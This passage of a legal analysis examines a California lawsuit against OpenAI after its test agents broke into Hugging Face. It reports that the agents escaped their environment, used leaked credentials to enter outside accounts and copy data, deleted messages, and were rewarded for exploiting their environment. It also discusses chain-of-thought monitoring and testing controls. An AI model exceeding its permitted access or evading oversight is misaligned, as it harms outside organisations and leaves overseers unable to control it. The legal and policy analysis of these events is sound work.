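LASST could find a better example in what OpenAI chose not to monitor. The company already had systems for reading agents' chains of thought but used them mainly on internal coding work. OpenAI now says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If staff left these tests unmonitored because they feared what monitoring would show, that would be close to what Pentalpha did to its lawyer. If they did so because of cost, or because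 they thought the test environment was secure, it would be negligent or perhaps reckless. No public evidence suggests that fear was the reason.

Other embarrassing facts in the report have the same limitation. OpenAI found that models had received rewards in training after exploiting parts of their environment, which probably reinforced the behaviour. It also accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". However, OpenAI says its investigation uncovered the training problem, and its remark about early signals expressly relies on hindsight. Both facts help show that OpenAI should have known, but the CDAFA requires actual knowledge.

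On the public record, LASST has a strong case for negligence, a respectable one for recklessness and a weak one for knowledge. Mishcon de Reya sees a similar difficulty in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, and asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real cyber harm. A California judge who thinks it should be would still have to apply the legislature's word, "knowingly".

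### The evidence that would decide it

The public record contains very little of what OpenAI's employees were thinking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company's report has essentially no verbatim reasoning from its models or its staff. METR's investigation doesn't fill the gap, since it concentrated on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July, after most of the warning signs. A few kinds of internal record could change the assessment considerably:

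- **The May team's notes.** They might show whether the team saw agents only browsing the web or also using other people's credentials, and whom it told.
- **The on-call discussion of 27 June.** Staff may have let the test continue because they thought the activity couldn't leave OpenAI's network. A message saying that it already had would be the best evidence LASST could hope to find.
- **The decision to resume on 7 July.** LASST needs to know who approved it, what they had read about the compromise, and whether anyone objected.
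- **The agents' deleted messages.** If staff read them first, their contents would help show what staff knew. If someone ordered their deletion to avoid reading them, that could support willful blindness.
- **Alerts and complaints from outside.** A warning from RubyGems or another affected organisation before July would do for LASST what Facebook's letter did in *Power Ventures*.

LASST can ask for these records in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. State attorneys general are looking for them too. By late August, according to Sabin, Alabama's had sent OpenAI a subpoena over the intrusion, and others had asked the company to preserve its internal documents.

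## The law that bars blaming the AI's autonomy

OpenAI might argue in court that its agents hacked Hugging Face on their own. Section 1714.46 of the Civil Code forbids some version of that argument. The section took effect more than six months before the intrusion, so LASST doesn't need it to apply retroactively.

LASST concludes from the section that OpenAI, as developer and deployer, is "thus responsible", according to the complaint as quoted in Bot Mutiny. But the section only bars certain defendants from using a particular defence, and they can still win for other reasons.

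### What the section provides

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) contains the official text, which has three subsections.

Subsection (a) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and can infer from its input how to produce outputs that influence "physical or virtual environments". OpenAI's agents easily fit this definition, since they worked out their own commands and changed things on another company's servers. The definition covers "explicit or implicit objectives", so the agents qualify even though nobody told them to enter Hugging Face.

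Under subsection (b), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". OpenAI Group PBC both developed and used the agents. It is less certain that the bar applies to the OpenAI Foundation. LASST would have to show that the Foundation itself developed, modified or used the agents, or persuade the court that controlling the developer is enough. The bill as introduced, which LegiPlex reproduces, covered only those who "developed or used" AI. Legislators had added "modified" by late April 2025, which extends the bar to companies that retrain someone else's model.

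Subsection (c) lists what a defendant may still present:

- "Any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability."
- Other evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity", meaning how much of the blame belongs to someone else.

OpenAI could use the second item to blame whoever left 14 users' credentials in a public dataset. That argument would be more useful in a suit for damages, where a court can reduce the award to reflect other people's fault. But LASST is asking for an injunction, which a court can't reduce by a percentage.

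### How AB 316 became law

Maggy Krell, a Democratic Assembly member, wrote the bill. The Children's Advocacy Institute, at the University of San Diego's law school, and the Organization for Social Media Safety sponsored it. Their main concern was chatbots that harm children. In her office's announcement of the signing, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Krell referred to cases in which AI had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide".

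Legislators heard about hacking, though it was a minor theme. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that May, lists cyberattacks among the tasks developers had tested AI agents on with some success. It also discusses AI systems that escape human control.

The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis of the bill for the Assembly's final vote, expressed concern that developers would argue that an AI's decision was an independent event that broke the chain of causation. It called the bill "largely preemptive" because no court had tested this defence.

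The closest example legislators had came from Canada. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards, but the airline refused it. A British Columbia tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It rejected the idea and awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars. According to the privacy committee's analysis, the autonomy defence didn't appear to have been used in California and would probably fail there.

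*California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*, a commentary by the law firm Baker Botts on JD Supra, states that "some AI developers have attempted to assert" the defence. The committee analyses give no example of a developer doing so, and Air Canada was only using a chatbot, not developing one. Still, the commentary's description of the bar as "narrow but targeted" seems right.

Three trade groups opposed the bill: TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber of Progress complained that it put "the cart before the horse" by barring a defense before anyone had settled when plaintiffs could sue. TechNet feared the bill would impose strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection rejected that objection, saying the bill "does not alter the basis for liability".

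By June, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had narrowed their objection, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) quotes. They accepted the bill's aim but worried that courts would exclude any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to "causation, foreseeability of harm, and the comparative fault of other parties". On 2 September the Senate added subsection (c), which names the same three subjects. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) still lists both groups as opponents on that date, perhaps because they had not had time to respond.

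The amended bill passed the Senate 38–0 on 8 September 2025 and the Assembly 78–0 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 13 October.

### A defence and a missing element

A defendant can raise an affirmative defence or deny an element of the claim. Suppose a cyclist sues a driver for running her down. If he replies that she waited too many years to sue, he is raising an affirmative defence, which he normally has to prove and which can defeat the claim even if everything she alleges is true. If he replies that he wasn't driving, he is denying an element of her claim, and she has to prove that he was. A law that abolished the time limit would stop him from arguing that she sued too late, but he could still deny that he was driving.

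LASST has to prove that OpenAI knowingly and without permission accessed Hugging Face's computers or caused them to be accessed. If it does, section 1714.46 clearly prevents OpenAI from using its agents' autonomy as a defense. It is less clear whether the section also makes any of this easier to prove. As of early December 2026, no court is known to have applied the section, and LASST's complaint is the only publicly reported filing that relies on it. There may be others in more ordinary cases that the press hasn't covered.

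### What it does to "causes"

On the broad reading, the section treats whatever an AI does as caused by whoever built or ran it, so OpenAI caused everything the agents did. Subsection (b) gives this reading some support because it says both that autonomy "shall not be a defense" and that "the defendant may not assert" it. If the first phrase already removes the defence, the second may be there to stop OpenAI from mentioning autonomy even to deny that it caused the access. The California Legislature's concurrence analysis also describes the bill as "streamlining causation" and ensuring that AI outputs are "legally tied to developers or users".

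On the narrow reading, the section removes a defense but doesn't change what LASST must prove. Subsection (c) supports this reading because it still allows evidence about causation, which would have little point if the section had already settled that question. The California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that plaintiffs must still establish "all the elements of their causes of action". The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, said that it would have liked a broader liability law, but that this bill didn't make a plaintiff's case any easier to prove.

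A court should give little weight to one sentence in the concurrence analysis that counts against the narrow reading. The sentence says defendants will argue that an AI "acted unforeseeably, a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". The privacy committee had already quoted that sentence in May, from an earlier analysis by the Assembly's judiciary committee, so it predates the September amendment, which expressly kept evidence about foreseeability.

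The narrow reading fits the text better, but the section must still affect causation, because the defence it bars is about what "caused" the harm. The section is most sensibly read as barring the argument that an AI's own decision was an independent cause. California's standard jury instructions already treat a similar argument, that a third party's conduct was a superseding cause, as an affirmative defence. That would explain why subsection (c) refers to "other" affirmative defences and groups evidence about causation with them.

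OpenAI could therefore still argue that a person "causes" access under the CDAFA only by directing it, since that is an argument about what the statute means. It could also argue that nobody would have expected an intrusion, but not that it escapes liability because the agents made the decision. The last two arguments will overlap in practice, because the best evidence that the intrusion was unexpected is what the agents did by themselves. A judge would have to let OpenAI use that evidence to show what it could have foreseen, but stop its lawyers from using it to blame the agents.

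An example in the California Legislature's concurrence analysis of AB 316 shows what a plaintiff still has to prove. An imaginary company, XYZ Corp., makes navigation software for self-driving cars and skips safety tests to save money. A car using the software meets an unmarked road closure, speeds up instead of stopping and badly injures a pedestrian. According to the analysis, the pedestrian would win whatever the AI "decided", but only if XYZ's "design or testing flaws are shown".

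### What it does to "knowingly"

The XYZ example concerns negligence, so the pedestrian needs to prove only that the company was careless. If she sued instead under a law against *knowingly* causing a collision, evidence that XYZ skipped some tests would not be enough, and section 1714.46 would not relieve her of having to prove knowledge. LASST is in much the same position, because its evidence of carelessness is stronger than its evidence of knowledge.

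LASST could reply that "we didn't know, because the agents acted alone" is the barred defence in different words. That argument has some appeal, since otherwise a company could benefit from giving its agents more freedom and watching them less. But subsection (b) concerns what caused the harm, and a company can cause harm without knowing about it. By saying that its staff knew nothing of the break-in, OpenAI is denying knowledge, an element that LASST has to prove.

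The legislative record also suggests that AB 316 doesn't supply the missing state of mind. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection asked how claims that require intent, such as fraud, would work "when an AI is the source of the alleged harm". It didn't answer, and left the need for new liability rules to "continuing inquiry". The committee probably would have answered if it had thought the bill settled the issue of intent.

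The same analysis describes AI systems as "tools used by human beings", not "responsible actors". That helps LASST treat the agents as OpenAI's instruments, but it may weaken LASST's allegation that the agents themselves acted "knowingly".

### "Harm to the plaintiff"

Quotations of subsection (b), including those in Bot Mutiny's article and the JD Supra commentary, often stop at "autonomously caused the harm" and omit the last three words, "to the plaintiff". Those words matter here because the agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, but the plaintiff is LASST. The harm LASST claims is diverted staff time, including time spent on three briefings.

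The section applies if the AI "is alleged to have caused a harm to the plaintiff". LASST alleges this, so it probably meets the condition at the start of the case. OpenAI may argue that LASST's own decision to hold briefings caused the lost hours. Subsection (c) allows that argument because OpenAI would be blaming LASST's choice, not the AI's autonomy.

Read literally, the phrase also limits the bar itself. OpenAI could not claim that the AI autonomously caused LASST's lost hours, but the bar would not stop it from claiming that the AI autonomously accessed Hugging Face's computers. This distinction hardly matters for a typical plaintiff, such as the injured pedestrian, because the AI's act and the harm are so close together. It matters for LASST because a public disclosure and a decision by its staff came between the AI's access and the lost hours.

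A court could reasonably reject OpenAI's distinction as too clever. The lost hours followed from the intrusion, so arguing that the agents alone were responsible for the intrusion amounts to arguing that they alone caused what came after it. In a letter, the bill's sponsor, the Children's Advocacy Institute, understood it to cover an AI that "harms someone or violates a law", but the enacted text mentions only harm. OpenAI's argument is respectable, though Hugging Face would not have to answer it if it sued on its own behalf.

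### Injunctions and a borrowed criminal law

The section probably covers LASST's claim. Its opening words, "In an action", aren't limited to actions for damages. California's Code of Civil Procedure defines an action to include a proceeding for "the redress or prevention of a wrong", and an injunction is meant to prevent a wrong. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also understood the bill to apply to "any civil action". OpenAI could point out that the legislators' examples all involve compensation for past injuries, but those examples are weak support for a limit that the text doesn't contain.

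The CDAFA is part of the Penal Code, but LASST's suit is a civil action, so the section can apply to it. The section probably would not apply in a prosecution for the same intrusion, because it is a Civil Code provision about harm to a "plaintiff". If it also changed what it means to "cause" access, the same conduct by OpenAI could violate the CDAFA in LASST's suit but not in a criminal trial. Courts usually try to avoid giving one statute two meanings, which is another reason to think that the section limits what a defendant may argue and doesn't change what the CDAFA forbids.

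### The same intrusion with and without the section

If the intrusion and a trial over it had both taken place before 2026, LASST could have brought the same UCL claim, and OpenAI would have had one more argument. The table assumes the narrow reading of the section.

| OpenAI's possible argument | Before section 1714.46 | Under section 1714.46 |
|---|---|---|
| The agents did it, so the company isn't responsible | Available, but likely to fail | Barred |
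| The agents' decision was an independent cause | Available, but untested | Barred |
| The agents went beyond the task OpenAI gave them | Available | Barred as an excuse, but relevant if LASST compares the agents to employees |
| Nobody could have foreseen the intrusion | Available | Available |
| "Causes" covers only access that someone directed | Available | Available |
| Nobody at OpenAI knew | Available | Available |
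| LASST lost no money or property | Available | Available |

The third argument, that a "rogue AI" acted outside the scope of its duties, is the hardest to classify. The privacy committee wondered whether owners would make it. If LASST compared the agents to employees, it would have to prove that they were acting within their task, and OpenAI could dispute that. If LASST relies on OpenAI's own conduct in running the test, the argument is another way of blaming the agents.

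The barred arguments were not OpenAI's best, and a court might well have rejected them without AB 316, for the reasons the Canadian tribunal gave Air Canada. AB 316 still helps LASST somewhat, because LASST can cite a statute in its first filing instead of arguing from general principles about software. The Senate's fiscal analysts expected the bill to encourage lawsuits that plaintiffs "otherwise would not have" filed, at a cost to the courts of about $10,500 for each eight-hour day. LASST's suit may be one of them, though neither the UCL nor the CDAFA required it to wait for AB 316.

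OpenAI is free to make the argument about foreseeability, and the Attorney General of California seems to have prepared for it. In his November complaint, he dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI and blames OpenAI's own decisions about testing. A plaintiff who can prove that those decisions were to blame needs section 1714.46 much less, because the case then rests on what people at OpenAI decided before the agents acted.

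## How a group that was not hacked can sue, and what it asks for

Even if OpenAI broke the CDAFA, the statute gives LASST no right to sue. Subsection (e)(1) of the California Legislature's *CA Penal Code § 502* (2024) lets "the owner or lessee" of the affected computer or data bring a civil suit if they suffer damage or loss.

Hugging Face could clearly sue for its losses, including the cost of checking whether the agents had altered or deleted anything. A court could also award attorneys' fees, and punitive damages if Hugging Face proved a willful violation with malice. Hugging Face has three years from the intrusion or from discovering the damage, whichever is later, so it could file as late as July 2029. Users whose private datasets the agents copied might also be able to sue, because the subsection covers data owners as well as computer owners.

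### Why Hugging Face is not suing

Whitmer says LASST sued because Hugging Face was doing nothing, for "structural reasons" he has not described. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, published soon after OpenAI's admission, had already called a suit between the two companies unlikely because they had spent two weeks praising each other's handling of the incident. Hugging Face's planned sale to Nvidia may be another reason it has not sued. A company in the middle of a sale has little desire to start a large lawsuit, especially against a firm that needs so many of its buyer's chips.

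A lawsuit would also draw attention to Hugging Face's security. Its monitoring tools had identified the activity as an attack but did not alert a person in time. Kyle Ryan of the security startup Pensar called the break-in "more of a defensive failure than exceptionally good offense". OpenAI's lawyers would presumably ask for every record of that failure. Hugging Face has not publicly given any of these reasons.

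Hugging Face's silence doesn't mean that the agents had permission in July, but it could make LASST's case harder to prove. Hugging Face holds the logs and employs the people who can say what outsiders may do on its servers. LASST can subpoena that evidence, but it wouldn't need to if Hugging Face were a willing plaintiff.

### Borrowing a law that LASST cannot enforce directly

A UCL claim over an "unlawful" practice relies on the rules of another law, as Justice Evans (2023) explains in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc.*

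The borrowed law can be a criminal statute that private plaintiffs cannot sue under directly. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), a company sued a supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to minors, which the Penal Code forbids. Lucky argued that private parties had no right to enforce that ban. The California Supreme Court let the suit go ahead because the plaintiff was enforcing the UCL, not the Penal Code. LASST is also suing under the UCL, based on a different section of the Penal Code.

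OpenAI has a somewhat better argument than Lucky had, because section 502 creates a private claim and limits it to owners and lessees. OpenAI could say that the legislature chose who may sue and that LASST is going around that choice. The main obstacle is *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), a dispute over a phone company that sold handsets below cost. The California Supreme Court held there that another law blocks a UCL claim only if it actually bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct. Section 502 does neither, and its subsection (e)(1) begins "In addition to any other civil remedy available", which suggests that the legislature expected other kinds of lawsuit.

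OpenAI might also argue that an accident during an internal test is not a "business practice". That argument seems weak, because OpenAI was testing models it sells or might sell, and California courts read the phrase to cover almost anything a business does that the law forbids. One occasion can be enough, because the UCL refers to an "act or practice".

As Evans notes, a private plaintiff suing under the UCL can get only an injunction or restitution, and the UCL itself authorises neither damages nor attorneys' fees. LASST does not seek damages, and could not have done so under the UCL. Restitution would require OpenAI to return money it had obtained from LASST, and there is no sign that it obtained any. To recover its fees, LASST probably has to rely on a separate California statute, which lets a court award them to a party whose successful suit enforces an important public right.

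A judge would decide the case without a jury, as is normal for UCL claims. The standard jury instruction on section 502 fits LASST's claim badly anyway, because the Judicial Council of California wrote it for owners and lessees, who must first prove their ownership.

### Whether OpenAI's testing was "unfair"

LASST's other ground, unfairness, doesn't require a violation of the CDAFA. Under *Cel-Tech*, which Evans quotes, a practice can be unfair "even if not specifically proscribed by some other law". LASST may badly need this ground, because its public evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew of the intrusion is thin. A judge who found that OpenAI was careless but didn't know of the intrusion would have to reject the borrowed CDAFA claim, though the judge could still find the testing unfair.

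LASST argues that OpenAI makes other people bear the cost of its risks. Economists call such a cost an externality. OpenAI avoided the expense and delay of tighter isolation, and Hugging Face had to rebuild its machines. According to Lotz, the complaint also alludes to a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to make cyber defence "an immediate leadership priority". LASST seems to be saying that OpenAI runs dangerous tests while telling everyone else to pay for protection.

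California courts have not settled what "unfair" means. *Cel-Tech* defined it for suits between competitors, in terms of harm to competition, and left other cases open. Appeals courts have since used three tests in consumer cases:

- **Weighing harm against usefulness.** Hacking tests are useful, because a developer needs to know what its models can do. But the right comparison is probably with the same tests in a better-isolated environment. The weaker isolation made the tests cheaper or faster at best, which is not much to set against a break-in.
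- **Violating a policy found in a particular law.** LASST can cite the opening of section 502, which describes protecting computers and data as "vital". OpenAI would answer that the same section punishes only knowing acts.
- **Substantial injury that the victims could not reasonably have avoided.** Courts took this test from federal consumer law, and it also asks whether the practice has benefits that outweigh the injury. OpenAI could point to Hugging Face's missed alert.

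OpenAI's answer about knowing acts may not help it much. In *Cel-Tech*, the court distinguished between failing to prohibit an activity and making it lawful. The legislature has not made careless hacking a crime under section 502, but nothing in the section protects it either.

LASST's status is a bigger difficulty. It is not OpenAI's competitor or, in this suit, its customer, and none of these tests was designed for a plaintiff like that. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, was in a similar position and also pleaded unfairness, but Evans expressly gave no view on the merits of its claim. The "unfair" ground is therefore less predictable than the CDAFA claim, though it fits the public evidence better.

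### What counts as losing money

Until 2004, anyone could bring a UCL suit on behalf of the general public without having suffered any harm. Some lawyers used this power to threaten small businesses with what opponents called "shakedown lawsuits". That November, California voters approved Proposition 64, which restricted who could sue. California's *Business and Professions Code section 17204* now allows suits by public prosecutors, who need no injury of their own, and by anyone who has suffered an actual injury and "lost money or property" because of the unfair competition.

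In *Kwikset Corp. v. Super. Ct* (2011), the California Supreme Court read those words as a two-part test. The plaintiff must have suffered an economic injury, and the unfair or unlawful practice must have caused it. James Benson and others had bought locks labelled "Made in U.S.A." that contained foreign parts, such as screws or pins from Taiwan. The locks worked, and the buyers didn't allege that they had paid too much. The court still held that they had lost money, because they would not have bought the locks if the label had been accurate.

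A group that spends staff time opposing a practice has less clearly "lost money" in the ordinary sense, a problem the California Supreme Court addressed in the Aetna case. Aetna, a health insurer, had a policy of warning doctors in its network who referred patients to doctors outside it, and of taking action against those who persisted. The California Medical Association estimated that its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to the policy. Two lower courts held that this staff time did not give the association the right to sue.

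The California Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Evans reasoned that an organisation has limited resources, so if its staff work on a new problem, it loses the value of what they would have done instead, even if their salaries would have been the same. That loss gives an organisation standing if it spent the resources in pursuit of a "bona fide, preexisting mission", in response to a practice that threatened the mission, and independently of any UCL lawsuit.

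In *Batten down the hatches*, Jones Day lawyers Ball, Billeci and Vogt wrote that the decision set the stage for a "seismic shift" in UCL litigation. It made possible suits like LASST's, which would probably have ended at once under the lower courts' rule.

### Applying the Aetna test to LASST

The table compares the medical association's evidence with what is publicly known of LASST's allegations.

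| What the plaintiff must show | California Medical Association | LASST |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine mission that predates the dispute | Has represented doctors and promoted public health since 1856 | Has worked on catastrophic risks from AI and biotechnology since 2024 |
| A threat to that mission | Aetna's policy put pressure on doctors' medical decisions | OpenAI's agents broke into another company |
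| Resources diverted | 200–250 hours of staff time | "Dozens of hours" of staff time |
| Work done to counter the practice | A guide for doctors, contacts with Aetna and a letter to regulators | Briefings for regulators, civil society and the public, three so far |
| Work separate from the lawsuit | Began about two years before it sued | Probably began no more than about ten weeks before it sued |

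The amount of time is the easiest item. "Dozens of hours" is much less than 200, but Evans wrote that an "identifiable trifle" of economic injury is enough. LASST should still be ready to show that it paid the staff who did the work, because the court limited its holding to organisations and distinguished earlier cases about people who spent their own unpaid time.

LASST can also show that it had a mission before July 2026. It existed for about two years before the intrusion and had already opposed OpenAI's restructuring. Aetna had warned the court about a hypothetical group, "Californians for Fair Competition", that might do a little advocacy and then sue whomever it liked. Evans replied that such a group would struggle to show a mission that made sense apart from UCL lawsuits. LASST differs from that group but resembles it more than a doctors' association does, because its whole purpose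 is legal advocacy. Its whistleblower fund and its lobbying of attorneys general help it show a separate mission, because neither depends on UCL lawsuits.

A threat to its mission is harder for LASST to show. Aetna's policy directly affected the medical association's members, while LASST is not known to have members or clients whom the agents harmed. Evans quoted a federal court's warning that an organisation can't create its own injury by spending money on a problem that would not otherwise affect it. OpenAI could argue that the intrusion did not make LASST any less able to do its work.

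LASST's best reply is *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. LT Napa Partners* (2015), an appeals court decision that Evans relied on. The Animal Legal Defense Fund had campaigned for California's ban on selling foie gras. The Fund found a Napa restaurant still serving it, and Fund staff spent months trying to persuade local authorities to act. The restaurant had done nothing to the Fund except continue a practice the Fund existed to stop. LASST exists to prevent harm from advanced AI, and a break-in by AI agents is such a harm. The comparison is good but imperfect, because the Fund was defending a specific ban it had fought for, while LASST had no part in passing the CDAFA, which is decades older than the group.

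How LASST used the time also matters. The complaint, as quoted by Sunil, says LASST had to educate people about "the facts, legal issues, and potential dangers". The medical association did more practical work, such as helping individual doctors and asking two state departments to take action. One federal appeals court has held that a threat to "pure issue-advocacy" isn't enough for standing, though Evans noted that the same court later doubted this. Evans avoided the question because the medical association also served its members, but LASST can't avoid it so easily. Its position would improve if it had used the briefings to explain how other companies could protect themselves or to ask regulators to investigate OpenAI.

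### The objections OpenAI is likely to raise

**The hours were preparation for the lawsuit.** A plaintiff can't count money spent on a UCL suit, or on preparing for one, as the injury needed to bring it. In *Two Jinn v. Government Payment Service* (2015), a bail agency had paid to investigate a rival it believed was unlicensed. An appeals court found that the agency lacked standing because it had been gathering evidence for its case.

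LASST has a problem here because it sued so soon after the intrusion. OpenAI named its own models as the intruders on 21 July, and LASST sued on 29 September. A lawyer who briefs regulators on the "legal issues" in August and drafts a complaint on the same issues in September does much the same research for both. But LASST doesn't have to separate every hour. Evans found it sufficient, at that stage, that "some or all" of the medical association's work was independent of its suit. A dated time record for one briefing, prepared before LASST had decided to sue, could help LASST a great deal.

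**Briefing people about AI is LASST's ordinary work, but that does not by itself rule out a loss.** In the Aetna case, an appeals court accepted a version of this objection, calling the staff's work typical of what the medical association did for its members, but the California Supreme Court reversed the decision. An organisation will nearly always respond to a threat with the kind of work it normally does, and it still loses the other projects its staff would have completed. LASST will have to name those projects. If it had planned to spend August giving talks on AI risk and only changed their subject to Hugging Face, it would struggle to show that it lost anything.

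**LASST chose to spend the time.** Aetna argued that the medical association's costs were caused by its own choice to respond, not by Aetna's policy. Evans answered that the response was voluntary but foreseeable, because doctors would obviously complain to their association and it would try to help them. It was also foreseeable that an AI safety group would respond to a publicised attack by AI agents, particularly a group that had recently campaigned against OpenAI's plans. But the chain of events is longer than in Aetna's case, because LASST presumably learned of the intrusion from public disclosures, not from anyone it represents. LASST's choice also raises a separate doubt about how the words "harm to the plaintiff" in section 1714.46 apply here.

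OpenAI will probably also cite the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*. The Aetna decision drew on a line of federal rulings that began with *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), in which the Court let a housing group sue over racial discrimination that had drained its resources. In the 2024 case, doctors' groups challenged the rules for an abortion drug and said they had spent money opposing them. The Court unanimously rejected their suit, called *Havens* an unusual case, and wrote that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". LASST's briefings about someone else's hacked servers look similar to that kind of spending.

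A San Francisco trial judge must still follow the California Supreme Court on what section 17204 means, and federal limits on standing don't directly bind state courts. But Proposition 64 expressly adopted the federal idea of injury, so OpenAI has a serious argument for asking the California Supreme Court to reconsider. For now, LASST has probably alleged enough to survive a demurrer on standing. It would need evidence later, because the medical association won only the right to have its standing decided on the facts.

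### The orders LASST wants

Press accounts of the complaint describe three requests, each for an order forbidding OpenAI from:

1. "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation, either directly or through AI agents;
2. "engaging in unlawful or unfair business practices";
3. "knowingly employing an unfair business practice that threatens serious harm on the public".

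LASST also asks for any other relief the court thinks proper, and Sunil reports that the group wants changes to OpenAI's development practices. There is no public report that LASST has asked for a preliminary injunction, so any order may have to wait until the end of the case.

The court has broad power to grant such orders. *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 17203* (2026) lets it restrain anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in unfair competition, and make whatever orders are necessary to prevent it. The words "has engaged" cover past violations. But an injunction is meant to prevent future wrongs, and California courts generally refuse one unless the conduct is likely to continue or recur. In *Madrid v. Perot Systems* (2005), for example, a plaintiff accused a consulting firm of helping energy companies manipulate California's electricity market. An appeals court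 saw no basis for an injunction, partly because the market had since changed.

### Whether it is likely to happen again

According to Constantin, LASST argues that OpenAI's agents will probably break out again unless the court intervenes. LASST cites the later-disclosed attacks on RubyGems and Australian government websites to support this. Bot Mutiny separately reports that an OpenAI agent got into a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June.

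OpenAI has also admitted that its agents used exposed credentials to reach four accounts on four other services during the July campaign. The agents relayed traffic through one account, used another for storage, and only read the other two. One of the accounts belonged to a customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power for AI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, gave a much higher total, calling the intrusion "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

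These incidents make it hard to describe July as a freak event, but their dates are a weakness. The RubyGems attack was in May and the Medicare intrusion in June, both before OpenAI could have learned anything from Hugging Face. The public accounts don't give dates for most of the 80 incidents, or the number that involved an outside company's computers. LASST's strongest evidence would be an intrusion after OpenAI changed its testing, but there is no public report of one.

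OpenAI says it has notified the owners of the four accounts, brought in CrowdStrike to check its findings and started monitoring its agents more closely. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said it had paused training. In late September it cancelled the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed to meet its safety standards. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short on "scope and authorization", meaning roughly whether it stays within what it has permission to do. A judge could see the cancellation as proof that OpenAI's checks now work, but OpenAI was still building models with a version of the problem that led to the lawsuit.

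The company's public defence has the same drawback. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered the attorney general's suit by calling misaligned model activity a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". A problem that no lab has solved is likely to recur, even if the company's complaint about being singled out is fair.

A defendant that stops once someone sues can still face an injunction. The lock company in *Kwikset* dropped its "Made in U.S.A." labels after Benson filed his suit, and the trial judge still ordered it not to use them. On the public record, LASST can probably show that another escape is likely enough to justify some kind of order. It would be harder to show that another *knowing* intrusion is likely, because there is so little evidence that the first one was knowing.

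### Whether an order to obey the law is specific enough

A company that disobeys an injunction can be punished for contempt of court, so the order must be clear about what it prohibits. Judges are wary of orders that only repeat a statute. In *NLRB v. Express Publishing* (1941), a newspaper had refused to bargain with a union, and federal officials ordered it not to violate the labour law in any way. The US Supreme Court narrowed the order, reasoning that one kind of violation doesn't justify exposing a company to contempt for every other kind. A court may still forbid conduct that resembles the original violation.

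LASST's second request fails that test almost completely, because "unlawful or unfair business practices" covers everything in the UCL, from hacking to misleading prices. The third is narrower, but OpenAI could reasonably ask which practices are unfair and how much harm is "serious". The first has the best chance because it concerns the same kind of act as the July intrusion, although it mostly repeats clause (c)(7) of the CDAFA.

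The *Kwikset* order is an example of a specific injunction. It identified the product, the state where the company sold it, the forbidden phrases and the fact that made them false, which was that the product contained any foreign-made part. An employee could tell from a box whether it broke the order. LASST's first request gives no instructions about how to build or run a test, so an OpenAI engineer could not tell whether a particular test would violate it.

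### What compliance would require when nobody directs the agents

OpenAI can't comply with LASST's first request just by telling its staff not to hack anyone, since nobody on its staff decided to hack Hugging Face. It could tell its agents not to, but they had already gone beyond the limits of their test. To keep agents out of other companies' computers, OpenAI would have to change the conditions in which they run, which the request doesn't mention.

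The word "knowingly" makes the gap worse. If a judge granted the order as LASST wrote it, and a new group of agents later escaped and entered a hospital's servers before anyone noticed, OpenAI could say that it didn't knowingly access anything or cause access, so it didn't violate the order. LASST would have to prove knowledge again in contempt proceedings, where it would normally also have to show that OpenAI was able to comply and willfully failed to. The order would therefore be weakest in the situation that led to the lawsuit. Removing "knowingly" would make the order stronger, but it would then forbid more than the CDAFA does, and LASST would need to base it on the "unfair" ground.

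Even a vague order might push OpenAI to change how it develops models, as Whitmer hopes, because no company wants to explain a second escape to a judge who has already ruled against it. But an order about people's decisions would be much easier to enforce. The events before the July intrusion suggest what it might contain:

- OpenAI may not run hacking tests on a network with any route to the internet, including through shared software tools.
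- Staff must stop a test as soon as they find that an agent has reached the internet without permission.
- They may not restart it until someone outside the testing team has reviewed the cause in writing.
- OpenAI must monitor the agents' actions and written reasoning while a test is running.
- It must promptly tell the owner of any outside system that an agent has entered.

People at OpenAI could follow or break each of these rules regardless of what the agents did. A court could check the records of a restart without deciding whether software can know things. For example, a team saw disallowed internet access around 26 May, more than a month before the agents entered Hugging Face. Under the second rule, OpenAI would have violated the order if that team had let the test continue.

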